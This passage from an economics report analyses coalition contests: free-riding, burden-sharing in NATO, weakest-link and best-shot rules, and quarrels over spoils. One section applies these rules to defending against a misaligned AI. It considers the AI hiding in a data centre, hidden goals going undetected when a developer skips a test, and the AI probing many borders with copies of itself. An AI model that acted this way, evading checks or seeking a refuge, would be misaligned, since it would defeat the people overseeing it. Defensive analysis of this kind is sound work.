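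Economists disagree about why subjects spend so much. Subjects may enjoy winning, care about earning more than others, feel loyal to their group even when it consists of strangers, or misjudge the odds. The explanation matters for a coalition facing a single opponent. If every subject wastes a few tokens through carelessness, a group of four wastes four times as many as one opponent and looks stronger for a reason unrelated to cooperation. Loyalty would be a more useful finding, because a single opponent has no group to be loyal to.

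Groups fight harder still when they can organise. Once members could pay to punish free-riders, Abbink's groups spent up to nine times the equilibrium amount. Groups whose members can talk to each other behave more like a single player, but when both sides talk, the extra effort largely cancels out and everyone earns less. In another experiment that Sheremeta describes, leaders recommended how much their members should contribute. Members tended to follow, especially when the leader's own pay was fixed. They contributed most under leaders who gained from high effort and least under leaders who gained from low effort, so a leader with the wrong incentives can weaken a group.

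### From the laboratory to states

Three to five students is close to the number of major powers in a typical wartime coalition, though such a group seems a poor model of a nation. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* found that groups of up to 100 subjects could provide a public good as well as small groups did, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. Field evidence is more mixed. *Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard community forests, and finds that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones.

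Punishment and binding agreements may not scale up so easily, because somebody has to set them up first. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let groups form institutions that enforce cooperation, an option that had helped small groups in earlier experiments. The institutions almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve members instead of four. Much of the evidence that groups overcome free-riding may therefore not apply to the nine countries, since it comes from groups half that size whose rules the experimenter enforces. Communication may work better as groups grow. In *Group size and common value public goods*, members of larger groups were slightly less truthful, but talking still helped, and it helped larger groups more.

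The difference in stakes is a bigger problem. The pleasure of winning may be worth the few dollars a subject loses by overspending, but a government that overspends loses soldiers and has to answer to taxpayers who don't share that pleasure. Subjects also know the exact size of the prize and cannot make a separate peace, so the experiments leave out the doubts and side deals that could weaken survival as a motive. On the other hand, governments have staffs to work out what their allies are doing, and they deal with the same allies for decades, which gives them time to retaliate against a free-rider or to learn how much free-riding their allies will tolerate.

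The experiments suggest that free-riding is weaker than the equilibrium predicts, but they are less informative about how weak it would be in a war. They make the 1% and 50% figures in the first row of the table hard to believe as forecasts for real groups, but they don't justify assuming that k is close to 1.

### Who pays for an alliance

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated the security that an alliance provides as a public good and asked how much of it each member would buy. In their example, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally, Little Atlantis, because it has more to protect. Big Atlantis needs to buy only enough to bring the alliance's total up to what it would have bought alone. That total is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought on its own, so Little Atlantis buys none.

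The outcome is less extreme if free protection makes Little Atlantis effectively richer, since it will spend part of that gain on defence. The prediction is still that the alliance as a whole spends too little and that its largest members pay more than their share.

Their figures for NATO in 1964 fit the second prediction fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, France 6.7% and West Germany 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Belgium, 3.3% for Denmark and 1.7% for Luxembourg. Across the 14 countries in their table, the rank correlation between national product and the share spent on defence is 0.49. The largest exception is Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7%. It was fighting colonial wars in Africa, which protected nobody else in the alliance. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

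The US had 60% of the 14 countries' combined output and paid 71% of their defence spending. In the quadratic model used earlier for the nine countries, stakes are proportional to resources, so effort grows with the square of resources and the US would have paid about 93%. The smaller allies evidently free-rode much less than that model predicts, though some of their spending served national purposes, as Portugal's did.

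An unequal coalition can be stronger than an equal one with the same resources, because a large member receives more of the benefit of its own effort and so behaves more like a commander. Suppose that one of the nine countries has 50 units and the other eight have 5 each, for the same total of 90. In the same model, the large country supplies 93% of the coalition's effort. The ratio of the coalition's effort to the tenth country's rises from 1 to about 1.7, and k rises from 0.33 to 0.58. The coalition then depends heavily on the large country staying in.

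Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, where Saudi Arabia had to cut production disproportionately to keep prices high for everyone. Factors other than size also matter. By NATO's estimates for 2025, Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia each spent a larger share of output on defence than the United States. All four border Russia, and that exposure apparently outweighed the temptation to rely on a much larger ally.

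Olson and Zeckhauser expected free-riding to fade in an all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity. When its allies add to its security, a country fighting for survival may put the whole gain into the war effort instead of diverting part of it to other uses. Britain maintained or even increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American mobilisation increasingly strengthened the Allied side. Peacetime budgets may therefore exaggerate how much allies would hold back during a war, though they are a better guide to how well armed the allies will be when it starts.

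## When the weakest or the strongest member decides

In the models so far, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' efforts. That suits troops at a front, where an extra battalion helps equally whichever country sends it. But a quarantine depends on the weakest member's effort. If one of nine neighbouring countries leaves a port open, the disease gets in however carefully the other eight inspect ships. A race to invent a decisive weapon depends on the strongest member's effort, since one working design is more useful than nine half-finished ones.

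Economists call these aggregation rules additive, weakest-link and best-shot. Under the weakest-link rule the group's strength is the lowest effort any member makes, and under the best-shot rule it is the highest. One formula, the constant-elasticity family, contains all three:

X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, X is the sum of the efforts. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the lowest effort, and as ρ rises towards infinity, X approaches the highest. When ρ is below 1, efforts are complements, meaning that each member's effort achieves more if the others contribute too. Suppose two members supply 20 units between them:

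| Rule | Split 10 and 10 | Split 16 and 4 | Split 20 and 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest link | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Complements, ρ = ½ | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Additive | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best shot | 10 | 16 | 20 |

### Who contributes under each rule

*Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) reports an experiment in which two identical groups of three compete under the lottery rule. In each group, one strong member values victory at 60 and two weak members each value it at 30. Each unit of effort costs one unit.

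The economist Kyung Hwan Baik showed that under the additive rule only the member who values victory most contributes, for the same reason that Little Atlantis left its defence to Big Atlantis. Here the strong member gives 15 units and the weak members give nothing. If each extra unit cost more than the last, as in the previous section, the weak members would also give something.

Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free-ride, because giving less than the others pulls the whole group down. Nobody gains by giving more than the others, so the least motivated members set the limit. Here all three give at most 7.5, and the strong member can't raise that level alone. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, found many equilibria of this kind. For example, if everyone in both groups expects an effort of 2, everyone gives 2. Only one equilibrium is coalition-proof,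 meaning that no set of members could profitably agree to abandon it. The coordination problem remains when the stronger group is certain to win. Modak Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan (2016) found four types of equilibrium for that case in *The max-min group contest*.

Under the best-shot rule at most one member of each group is active, since any effort below the group's highest achieves nothing and whoever is making it would do better to stop. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, proved that the active member may not be the strongest. In one equilibrium of the example each strong member gives 15, but in another one weak member of each group gives 7.5 and the strong members give nothing. An idle strong member then has an even chance of winning 60 and so expects 30. To take over, the strong member would have to match the weak member's 7.5 units before any further effort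 improved the group's chances. The best such attempt would take 13.7 units, raise the chance of winning to 65% and reduce the strong member's expected payoff to 25.

In general, the most motivated member can stay idle if their stake is no more than (1 + √p)² times the active member's, where p is the group's chance of winning. The limit is 2.9 when p is one half, and it can't exceed 4. A coalition could therefore leave a decisive project to a government whose stake is a third of the most motivated member's, but not to one whose stake is a tenth.

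Chowdhury and colleagues argue that these equilibria help explain why strong countries join alliances. A strong country would gain little from allies if it always did the work itself, but it has a reason to join if it might leave the work to them.

### The loss compared with a single commander

The same reasoning gives the coordination efficiency k when the opponent is unitary and costs are constant. Under the additive and best-shot rules, k is the active member's stake divided by the sum of all members' stakes. Under the weakest-link rule, a commander must add one unit from every member to raise the group's strength by one, and so acts on the average stake. The members act on the lowest stake, so k is at most the lowest stake divided by the average.

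If the nine countries have equal stakes, k is 1/9 under the additive and best-shot rules and can reach 1 under the weakest-link rule. If one government instead doubts that the threat is real and values victory only a tenth as much as the others, k hardly changes under the additive rule but falls from 1 to 0.11 under the weakest-link rule. The other eight would then do better to pay for the ninth country's defences than to strengthen their own.

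A weakest-link coalition can also be weak even when k is 1. If each of the nine countries guards its own border with 10 units, and the tenth can send all 30 of its units against any one of them, R is one third instead of three. The aggregation rule affects both the resource ratio and the share of it that coordination failures waste.

### Complements and large groups

Between the additive and weakest-link rules, complementarity can favour the larger group. Cheikbossian and Fayat find that with constant costs and a public prize, any complementarity makes the larger group more likely to win. With a private prize, this happens only if ρ is below ½. When ρ is ½, a group of a hundred facing a single opponent wins 99% of the time if the prize is public and 50% if it is private. Under the additive rule, it wins 50% of the time if the prize is public and 1% if it is private. With a private prize,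 the larger group's members are also better off only if ρ is at most one third.

Much of this advantage is built into the formula. When ρ is ½, two members who each supply 10 units count as 40, and four count as 160. When ρ is −1, a second member who supplies as much as the first halves the group's strength, so Cheikbossian and Fayat exclude negative values. Demonstrations are one of their examples of real complementarity, because a crowd in one place on one day achieves more than the same people protesting separately. But if the formula is rescaled so that equal contributions add up, identical members contribute the same amounts as under the additive rule. Even with the built-in advantage, k remains 1/n, because a commander would benefit from it too.

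In a 2013 paper that Cheikbossian and Fayat summarise, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel found that when members value a public prize differently, groups whose members' efforts are more complementary do worse than similar groups with less complementarity. In these groups, keen members can't fully make up for reluctant ones.

### Two hundred members

The rules also give different results when everyone tries equally hard and success depends on chance. Suppose 200 countries, roughly the number in the world, each guard a border that holds with probability 0.99. If the failures are independent, all 200 borders hold with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the 200 countries instead each run a research project with an independent 0.01 chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

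With nine countries the figures are almost reversed, at 91% for the borders and 9% for the research. Adding members makes a weakest-link defence more likely to fail and a best-shot effort more likely to succeed. To have a 90% chance of holding all 200 borders, each country would have to cut its failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. A second, independent barrier behind each border would be cheaper. An intruder would then have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both barriers in a given country, and the whole defence would hold 98% of the time.

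These results depend heavily on scanners and ideas failing independently. If all 200 countries bought the same scanner, and the scanners all failed together or not at all, the borders would hold 99% of the time. If all 200 laboratories pursued the same idea, the research would succeed only 1% of the time. Shared methods can therefore make a quarantine safer but an invention less likely, though a shared scanner also gives an enemy a reason to study it. The 13% figure also assumes that the enemy tests every border. If the enemy could try only ten, the defence would hold 90% of the time.

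### What people do under each rule

Sheremeta had 108 students play the contest described above, in groups that changed every round. The last column of this table gives the strength each group would have if a single commander ran it for the benefit of all three members:

| Rule | Strong member, predicted and observed | Each weak member, predicted and observed | Group strength, predicted and observed | Strength under a commander |
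| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 15 and 18.9 | 0 and 10.8 | 15 and 40.5 | 30 |
| Best shot | 15 and 15.2 | 0 and 4.7 | 15 and 19.9 | 30 |
| Weakest link | 7.5 and 7.7 | 7.5 and 7.0 | 7.5 and 4.8 | 10 |

Average individual efforts under the weakest-link rule were very close to the best equilibrium, and there was almost no free-riding. Yet these groups reached only 48% of the strength a commander would have chosen, compared with 66% under the best-shot rule and 135% under the additive rule. Members gave similar amounts on average but often gave different amounts in a given round, which wasted about a third of their effort. Their efforts became more alike with experience. In later experiments covered by Sheremeta's review, most weakest-link groups cooperated very well once their members could talk to each other.

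Under the best-shot rule, the strong member usually made the group's highest effort, as in the more intuitive equilibrium. But strong members made no effort 26% of the time, compared with 12% under the additive rule, so some groups probably relied on a weaker member.

Sheremeta also matched a group with stakes of 90, 15 and 15 against one with stakes of 60, 30 and 30. Theory predicts that the first group will win 60% of the time under the additive and best-shot rules, because it has the most motivated member, and 33% of the time under the weakest-link rule. It actually won 41% of additive contests, 56% of best-shot contests and 42% of weakest-link contests. It won fewer additive contests than predicted because the members of the other group with stakes of 30 contributed heavily. The previous section's case for relying on one dominant ally may therefore be too strong where ordinary members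 will contribute more than is in their own interest.

### Duplicated effort

Members of a best-shot group may not know who else is working on the problem. Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), in *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, consider groups in which several members act at once, each choosing an amount at random. Suppose there are two groups, the group with the best effort always wins, and victory is worth 100 to each member. A group spends 50 on average when each side has one active member, but only 29 when each side has four, and its best effort then averages 21. Each member holds back in the hope that someone else will do better, and whatever the other three spend is wasted. In equilibria of this kind, a larger group is less likely to win, so the group-size paradox returns. Members on both sides gain from the weaker competition, but a coalition facing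 a unitary opponent could not count on the opponent holding back too.

Information can reduce this waste. In *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026), people decide whether to join their group before choosing how much to invest. Telling entrants who else in their own group has joined, and how much each values winning, always raises the expected best effort. For two groups of four, with no cost of joining and values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the paper's formulas give an increase from about 17 to 36. Telling everyone about the other groups' members as well brings in more entrants but can lower total investment.

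This result assumes that once members know each other's stakes, the one who values victory most will act. A list of members therefore prevents duplicated effort, but the group also needs an agreement about who will act, because the member with the most at stake may otherwise stay idle.

### Members who want their side to lose

Some members may do worse if their own side wins. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, give the example of regions competing for an airport, which brings jobs to some residents and noise to others. In their model, members can add to their group's effort or sabotage it, and each unit of sabotage cancels θ units of that effort.

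Suppose the keenest member on each side values victory at 100 and exerts 25 units of effort, so each side wins half the time. A member who would lose L if their own side won faces an expected loss of L/2. Cancelling all of the group's effort would take 25/θ units of effort, so the member gains from doing so when θL exceeds 50. Either full sabotage or none is always at least as good for the member as partial sabotage, because each unit of effort removed reduces the group's chance of winning by more than the last.

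When θL is below 50 in both groups, nobody sabotages. When it is above 200 in both, nobody helps, and one member of each group sabotages it. Between these values, there is no equilibrium in which every member chooses a fixed amount.

Baik and Lee use an additive rule, but sabotage is likely to be more effective in a weakest-link defence, where opening one gate can undo the work of every guard. If θ is 10, a member who stands to lose just over 5 from victory has enough reason to commit sabotage, even though the keenest member stands to gain 100. An enemy could create such members by promising them power or money if their own side loses. The model assumes that everyone knows each member's stake, but a real saboteur would try to hide theirs.

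### Which rule fits a defence against an AI

What happens when one member stops contributing shows which rule applies to a defensive task. The task is weakest-link if everyone else's work loses most of its value, additive if the coalition loses only that member's share, and best-shot if the coalition loses nothing unless that member was making the largest contribution.

The answer can depend on what the AI needs. If a misaligned AI could survive in a single data centre, every country with a data centre would have to keep it out, so denying it a refuge would be a weakest-link task. If it needed a tenth of the world's computing power to be dangerous, one careless small country would matter much less and the task would be closer to additive. Producing drones, ammunition and electricity for a long war would also be mostly additive.

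Finding a reliable way to detect hidden goals in an AI would be a best-shot task, provided the discoverer shared the method. Applying it might then be a weakest-link task, because one developer who skipped the test could release an AI with hidden goals even if everyone else had tested theirs. Varied projects and a clear leader help with discovering the method, while common standards and aid for the least willing or least able developers help with applying it.

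An AI that could choose where to attack would look for weakest-link tasks, and one that could run many copies of itself might test all 200 borders instead of ten. Defenders could respond by adding independent layers, so that a single failure would not let the attack succeed. Laboratory evidence on this kind of contest is thin. In 2015 Sheremeta noted that no experiment had yet matched a best-shot group against a weakest-link group, which roughly corresponds to an attacker that needs one success against defenders who must all hold.

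## Conflict over the spoils after victory

Victors often quarrel over the prize, a possibility that the last two sections ruled out by assumption. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. Allies may also prepare for the quarrel long before they win. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) quotes instructions that American officers received in January 1941, before the US had entered the war. The instructions warned that the British never forgot their postwar interests and told the officers to protect America's own.

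An alliance therefore has two drawbacks for its members. They free-ride on each other against the enemy, and if they win anyway, they may use up much of the prize's value in fighting over it. In the simplest models, players gain nothing by allying and can lose a great deal, yet alliances are common. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle.

### Two players against a third

Suppose three identical players compete for a private prize worth v under the lottery rule, and each unit of effort reduces a player's payoff by one unit. If they all fight separately, each exerts 2v/9 units of effort and wins with probability 1/3, so each player's expected payoff is v/3 − 2v/9 = v/9.

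If two of the three players ally but will fight each other for the whole prize after a victory, each will spend v/4 in that second contest and have an even chance of winning it. Beating the third player is therefore worth only v/2 − v/4 = v/4 to each ally, while the third player still values victory at v. By the formula for Olson's argument, the allies' combined effort is a quarter of their opponent's, so they win 20% of the time. If they split that effort equally, each expects 0.03v, less than a third of what each could expect alone.

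If the allies can commit to an equal split, each values victory at v/2 and they win a third of the time. They win half the time if the prize is public, because each then values victory at v.

| Arrangement | Pair's effort | Third player's effort | Chance that one of the pair wins | Each of the pair expects | Third player expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alliance | 0.44v | 0.22v | 67% | 0.11v | 0.11v |
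| Alliance, then a fight | 0.04v | 0.16v | 20% | 0.03v | 0.64v |
| Alliance, equal split | 0.11v | 0.22v | 33% | 0.11v | 0.44v |
| Equal split under one commander | 0.25v | 0.25v | 50% | 0.125v | 0.25v |
| Alliance, public prize | 0.25v | 0.25v | 50% | 0.375v | 0.25v |

Boudreau and Sanders point out in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements* that an alliance with an equal split quadruples the enemy's expected gain. The allies' own expected gains do not change, so any cost of setting up the alliance would leave them worse off. Even putting the allies under a single commander would raise each one's expected gain only from 0.11v to 0.125v. By contrast, two players who both enjoy a public prize have a common interest whether or not they sign a treaty.

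The problem gets worse in larger alliances. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) gives a formula by which n victors who fight over the prize use up (n − 1)/n of it, leaving each with an expected v/n². Nine victors would waste eight ninths of the prize. If they expect this and costs are constant, k falls from 1/9 under an equal split to 1/81, and their chance of beating the tenth country falls from 10% to about 1%.

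The spoils matter much less when the members are mainly fighting to survive. Suppose each of the nine values its survival at 100, and the tenth country's land is worth 90 in total. Each member's stake in victory is 110 if they expect to split the land evenly and about 101 if they expect to fight over it, so the prospect of a later fight hardly affects their effort. That prospect would have a large effect if the later fight could destroy some of the victors. A country that expected a one-in-three chance of being destroyed in it would value the first victory about a third less.

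### When an alliance is worth less than its parts

Theories of coalitions commonly assume that a group is worth at least as much as its members are separately, since they could always keep acting as they did before. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, question this assumption for conflicts. In their model, an alliance makes the conflict sequential, with the allies fighting the outsider first and each other later. They find that no two of three players gain by allying when the players differ in strength but are equally opposed to one another, or when they are equally strong but two of them want similar things. According to Konishi and Pan, this result holds even though Esteban and Sákovics assume that each extra unit of effort is harder to provide than the last, which normally favours larger groups.

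In the table's example, two players who ally and then fight each other expect 0.06v between them, compared with 0.22v if they never ally. They can't keep acting as they would alone because the alliance changes what each gets from a victory. A player alone could win the whole prize in a single contest, but allies who win must then put effort into a second contest against each other.

Whether an alliance is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. In the three-way contest, all three players fight at once, so one of the two potential allies wins the prize two thirds of the time even without an alliance. In a real war, a country's alternative may be to wait while the enemy defeats its neighbour and then face the enemy alone. An alliance could then be worthwhile even if its members expect to quarrel later.

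### Saving strength for the second fight

In the three-player example, the allies have fresh resources for their second contest, but often fighting the enemy would leave them with less to use against each other. James Byrnes, an American politician who attended the Yalta conference in 1945, recalled Stalin saying that unity was not so difficult in wartime but would become hard once the common enemy was gone. Konrad and Morath (2021), in *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, cite this remark and then model two allies who must use the same resources for both fights.

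In one model, each ally has a budget that only it knows. If the allies' combined contributions reach a certain threshold, the group wins, and the ally with more resources left over takes the whole prize. Leftover resources have no other value, so an ally's only reason to hold back is to compete for the prize. The hold-up problem is especially severe because resources given to the common effort can't be used in that second contest.

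Suppose each ally's budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the group needs 20 to win. In one equilibrium, an ally contributes the full 20 if it has at least 40 and otherwise contributes nothing. An ally with 30 has enough to contribute, but it does better to hold back and hope that its partner has a little more. A partner with 45 would contribute 20, keep 25 and lose the second fight. The group fails whenever both allies have less than 40, which happens 16% of the time. A single commander would fail only when the allies had less than 20 between them, which happens 2% of the time. If the group needs 50, it fails 56% of the time, compared with 12.5% under a single commander.

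Konrad and Morath also find equilibria in which the two allies share the cost, and they stress that groups often succeed despite the rivalry. In their model, unlike Niou and Zeigler's, allies cannot use the same weapons against the enemy and then against each other.

### How an alliance can still pay

One solution is to limit what the allies can spend fighting each other. In an all-pay auction, the most decisive kind of contest, two equal players expect to gain nothing, so allies who foresee such a fight have no reason to beat the enemy. But if the prize is 100 and neither can spend more than 20 in a single contest, both spend 20 and each expects to gain 30, which gives them a reason to beat the enemy. Konrad and Kovenock (2008), in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints*, add such budget limits to a contest among three players, and Konishi and Pan report that the two players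 with the tighter budgets can then gain by allying. The limits must be intermediate. In the example, the allies would again expect to gain nothing if the limit were 50 or more, while a very low limit would let a richer enemy outspend both allies together.

Complementary efforts can also make an alliance worthwhile, but they must be strongly complementary if the allies expect to fight each other afterwards. With the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section, two allies facing a third player do better than they would alone only if ρ is below about 0.3. At that level, two members who each supply 10 units have a combined effective effort of about 100. If the allies can commit to an equal split, any complementarity is enough.

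Allies can also gain by sharing information. In a model that Konishi and Pan summarise, each player knows only its own budget but can reveal it to allies. Merging two alliances then never leaves anyone worse off. In another model, by Konrad and Wolfgang Leininger, the members fight the enemy as hard as a commander would want, and their leader then pays them peacefully. The threat of a wasteful internal fight sustains this arrangement.

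The most direct solution is for allies to agree in advance on a binding division of the prize. An equal split prevents the second fight but not the free-riding. Sharing in proportion to effort prevents both, but each ally's expected payoff is then v/9, the same as if it fought alone.

Boudreau and Sanders combine proportional sharing with cost savings, such as air support that reduces the cost of ground fighting. If allying cuts the cost of effort by a fifth, the allies in their model have a 77% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.148v each. With the same savings and an equal split, they have only a 38% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.133v each. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that a superpower friendly to both allies, or the allies' own interest in keeping the alliance going, could enforce the sharing agreement.

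They see some support for their argument in NATO's history. The link between size and defence spending that Olson and Zeckhauser found for 1964 disappeared after 1967, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces and each member benefited more from its own. Its disappearance fits the idea that allies free-ride less when their benefits depend on their contributions, though the link was present again in the 2010s. But the members were sharing protection, not spoils. The change of doctrine also made their forces more complementary, so it is hard to tell whether this or the closer tie between contributions and benefits reduced free-riding.

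### What former allies do in experiments

Ke and colleagues tested the three-player contest in a 2010 version of *Brothers in arms*, in which 240 students played 12 rounds with changing partners for a prize of 450 tokens. Some pairs of allies split the prize equally if they won, while others had to fight each other for it. In equilibrium, allies who split the prize spend 50 tokens between them and the lone player spends 100. When the allies must fight each other, these amounts fall to 18 and 72. In the later rounds of the experiment, allies who split the prize spent about 148 between them, and the lone player spent about 137. Allies who had to fight each other spent nearly as much as those who split the prize. Free-riding was thus much milder than predicted, and the prospect of a second fight had no clear effect.

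The published article's conclusions differ from those of the earlier version. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies who would share the spoils peacefully together spent half as much as the lone player, as theory predicts. Allies who expected to fight each other spent even less. Former allies also fought each other harder than strangers did, whereas the earlier version reported no significant difference.

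In both versions, fighting on the same side didn't make the winners gentler with each other. In the earlier one, former allies used up 76% of the prize in the later rounds of their internal fights, compared with 80% for strangers and an equilibrium prediction of 50%. Former allies were more likely than strangers to say they had tried to keep their efforts low for both players' benefit (38% against 17%), but this did little to reduce their spending.

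In a second experiment, reported in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), 282 students played 24 rounds for the same prize. After a victory, each ally now voted to split the prize or fight for all of it, and a single vote to fight was nearly always enough to start a fight. Players who cared only about money would never have fought, because an equal split gave each of them 225 tokens and a fight had an expected value of 112.5. Yet 24% of winning alliances fought. In these fights, each former ally spent 165 tokens on average, which left an expected gain of only 60.

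Allies fought more often when the peaceful division was unequal. In one version, the computer randomly assigned 70% of the prize to one ally and 30% to the other after they had won. The smaller share was 135 tokens, still more than a fight was worth, but 54.5% of winning alliances fought. Allies seem to have expected this. Under an equal split, each contributed roughly 54 tokens against the lone player, and under the unequal split each contributed about 17 fewer. The lower contributions are evidence of a hold-up effect and support the published version of *Brothers in arms* over the earlier one.

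Allies who had contributed 100 tokens more than their partner were also about 10 percentage points more likely to choose to fight, and a larger gap in either direction made the fight more intense. A coalition that depends on one dominant member may therefore be strong against the enemy but likely to break up afterwards, at least if it divides the spoils equally. Giving the dominant member more might help, but the experiment can't show whether allies would accept unequal shares that reflected their contributions, because chance alone decided who got 70%.

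Peace declarations made little difference to how often winning allies fought. When allies had to announce in advance whether they meant to split the prize, 89% promised to do so, but 25.4% of winning alliances still fought. When only the experimenters saw the declarations, 81% promised to split and 27.5% of winning alliances fought. However, players whose partner publicly announced a plan to fight contributed about 31 tokens less to the alliance. Promises might be more effective between governments, because the students were anonymous and kept changing partners, so breaking a promise couldn't damage their reputation. But the experimenters carried out every split that both allies had voted for, and governments often have nobody to do that.

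Loyalty may still give people a reason to ally, as Konrad suggests in his survey. *Fight Alone or Together* (Ke, 2013) reports an experiment with 216 participants that compared contests among three individuals with contests between a pair and a lone player. The pair divided any winnings according to effort, so in theory the alliance should have changed nothing. But lone players facing a pair spent much less or dropped out. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players choose whether to ally and found that their effort rose when they allied voluntarily. Weakly motivated players were keener to join, hoping to free-ride, while strongly motivated players preferred to fight alone.

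## Arming against an ally while a common enemy stands

In the last section's models, allies turned on each other only after beating the enemy. But an ally can do so at any time, and governments have to buy arms before they know whether it will. Niou and Zeigler cite Thucydides, in whose history envoys from Mytilene explain that fear, more than friendship, had kept their city and Athens allied. In Niou and Zeigler's model, which builds on this idea, fear of an ally improves the allies' odds against the enemy.

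### Guns versus butter

In a guns-versus-butter model such as Hirshleifer's, each actor divides fixed resources between arms and production. An enemy that puts more into arms lowers its opponents' chance of winning and also leaves less for them to win. Niou and Zeigler leave out settlements, so their players always fight.

Suppose three players have 30 units each. Without alliances, each spends 20 on arms and expects to end up with 10, as in the example at the start of the report. Now two of them ally against the third. If they win, each keeps whatever it did not spend on arms, and they divide the enemy's unspent resources in proportion to their own arms. If they lose, the enemy takes everything. Let q be one ally's arms, Q the two allies' combined arms and E the enemy's arms. Under the lottery rule, the ally expects

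Q/(Q + E) × [30 − q + (q/Q)(30 − E)]

There is also a probability, θ, that the alliance breaks up. In that case all three fight each other and the winner takes everything unspent, so the ally expects

q/(Q + E) × (90 − Q − E)

Each ally chooses its arms to maximise (1 − θ) times the first expression plus θ times the second. The enemy's expected payoff is E/(Q + E) × (90 − Q − E) whether or not the alliance holds. Everyone knows θ and chooses arms before learning whether the alliance holds.

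To write the solution, let b be the enemy's share of all resources and let K = b + θ(1 − b). The chance that the enemy loses is then (1 + K)/3. With three equal players, b is one third:

| Chance of break-up, θ | Each ally's arms | Enemy's arms | Enemy loses | Allies win together | Each ally expects | Enemy expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 44% | 44% | 11.1 | 27.8 |
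| ¼ | 11.25 | 22.5 | 50% | 38% | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| ½ | 13.9 | 22.2 | 56% | 28% | 11.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Allies under one commander | 11.25 | 22.5 | 50% | 50% | 11.25 | 22.5 |

### Why fear improves the odds

Two allies who trust each other completely hold two thirds of all resources but win only 44% of the time. Most of their advantage disappears because of the paradox of power, which leads the poorer enemy to put 74% of its resources into arms. Even if a single commander controlled both allies' resources, they would only match the enemy's 22.5 units of arms and win half the time. The remaining drop to 44% comes from free-riding between the allies.

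At the amounts in the first row, one more unit of arms from an ally raises the pair's chance of winning by 1.39 percentage points. That ally would have 25 units after a victory, so the higher chance is worth 0.347 units to it. A larger share of the spoils is worth another 0.097. The extra arms reduce its expected income by only 0.444 units, because it would have lost that unit to the enemy 56% of the time anyway. The gains equal the loss, so the ally adds no more arms. This is free-riding, because the ally ignores the 0.347 units that its partner would also gain from the higher chance of winning, which a commander would count.

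If the alliance were certain to break up, the same unit would bring the ally a net gain of 0.75, because it would improve the ally's chances of taking output from both its partner and the enemy, and of keeping its own from both. As θ rises, this motive gets more weight and both allies arm more. The enemy's arms hardly change between θ = 0 and θ = ½, so its odds get worse.

A distrustful alliance is no stronger than a united one in any useful sense. A commander could also choose 27.8 units of arms and win 56% of the time, but the extra victories would not be worth the lost production. Measured as before by the two sides' efforts, k is 0.8 at full trust and 1.25 when θ is ½. A value above 1 means the allies arm more than is in their common interest. They do best when θ is ¼, where distrust leads them to arm exactly as much as a commander would choose. Even there, their gain from distrust is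 only about 1%, though Niou and Zeigler describe it as considerable.

Free-riding is worse in a larger alliance, so there is more of it for mutual fear to offset. If the nine countries fight the tenth and the same equations apply to each of them, they win 30% of the time at full trust, 50% when θ is 1/3 and 60% when θ is 1/2. Under a single commander, they would win 50% of the time.

At full trust, two allies' chance of winning is (1 + b)/3, where b is the enemy's share of all resources. Oddly, this means their chance falls as the enemy gets weaker, from 44% when the enemy has a third of all resources to 42% when it has a quarter. Once the enemy has less than about 24%, the allies' chance rises as the enemy weakens, because the enemy no longer has enough resources to arm as much as it would like. Two equal allies facing an enemy with a tenth of all resources win 60% of the time.

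### Who carries the burden

Distrust can also change which ally spends a larger share of its resources on arms. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the larger ally has 46% of all resources, the smaller has 29% and the enemy has 25%. At full trust, the larger ally spends 37% of its resources on arms and the smaller only 1.4%, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would predict. When θ is ½, the larger ally spends just over 35% and the smaller about 45%. The smaller ally has more to fear from a break-up, and the larger one takes advantage of this by arming slightly less than it would at full trust.

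Niou and Zeigler suggest that this explains why Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania raised their defence budgets as they came to doubt that NATO would defend them. But θ is the chance that allies fight each other, whereas these countries feared that their allies would abandon them. That fear may well make a small country arm, but for a different reason from the one in the model.

### Joining the stronger side or opposing it

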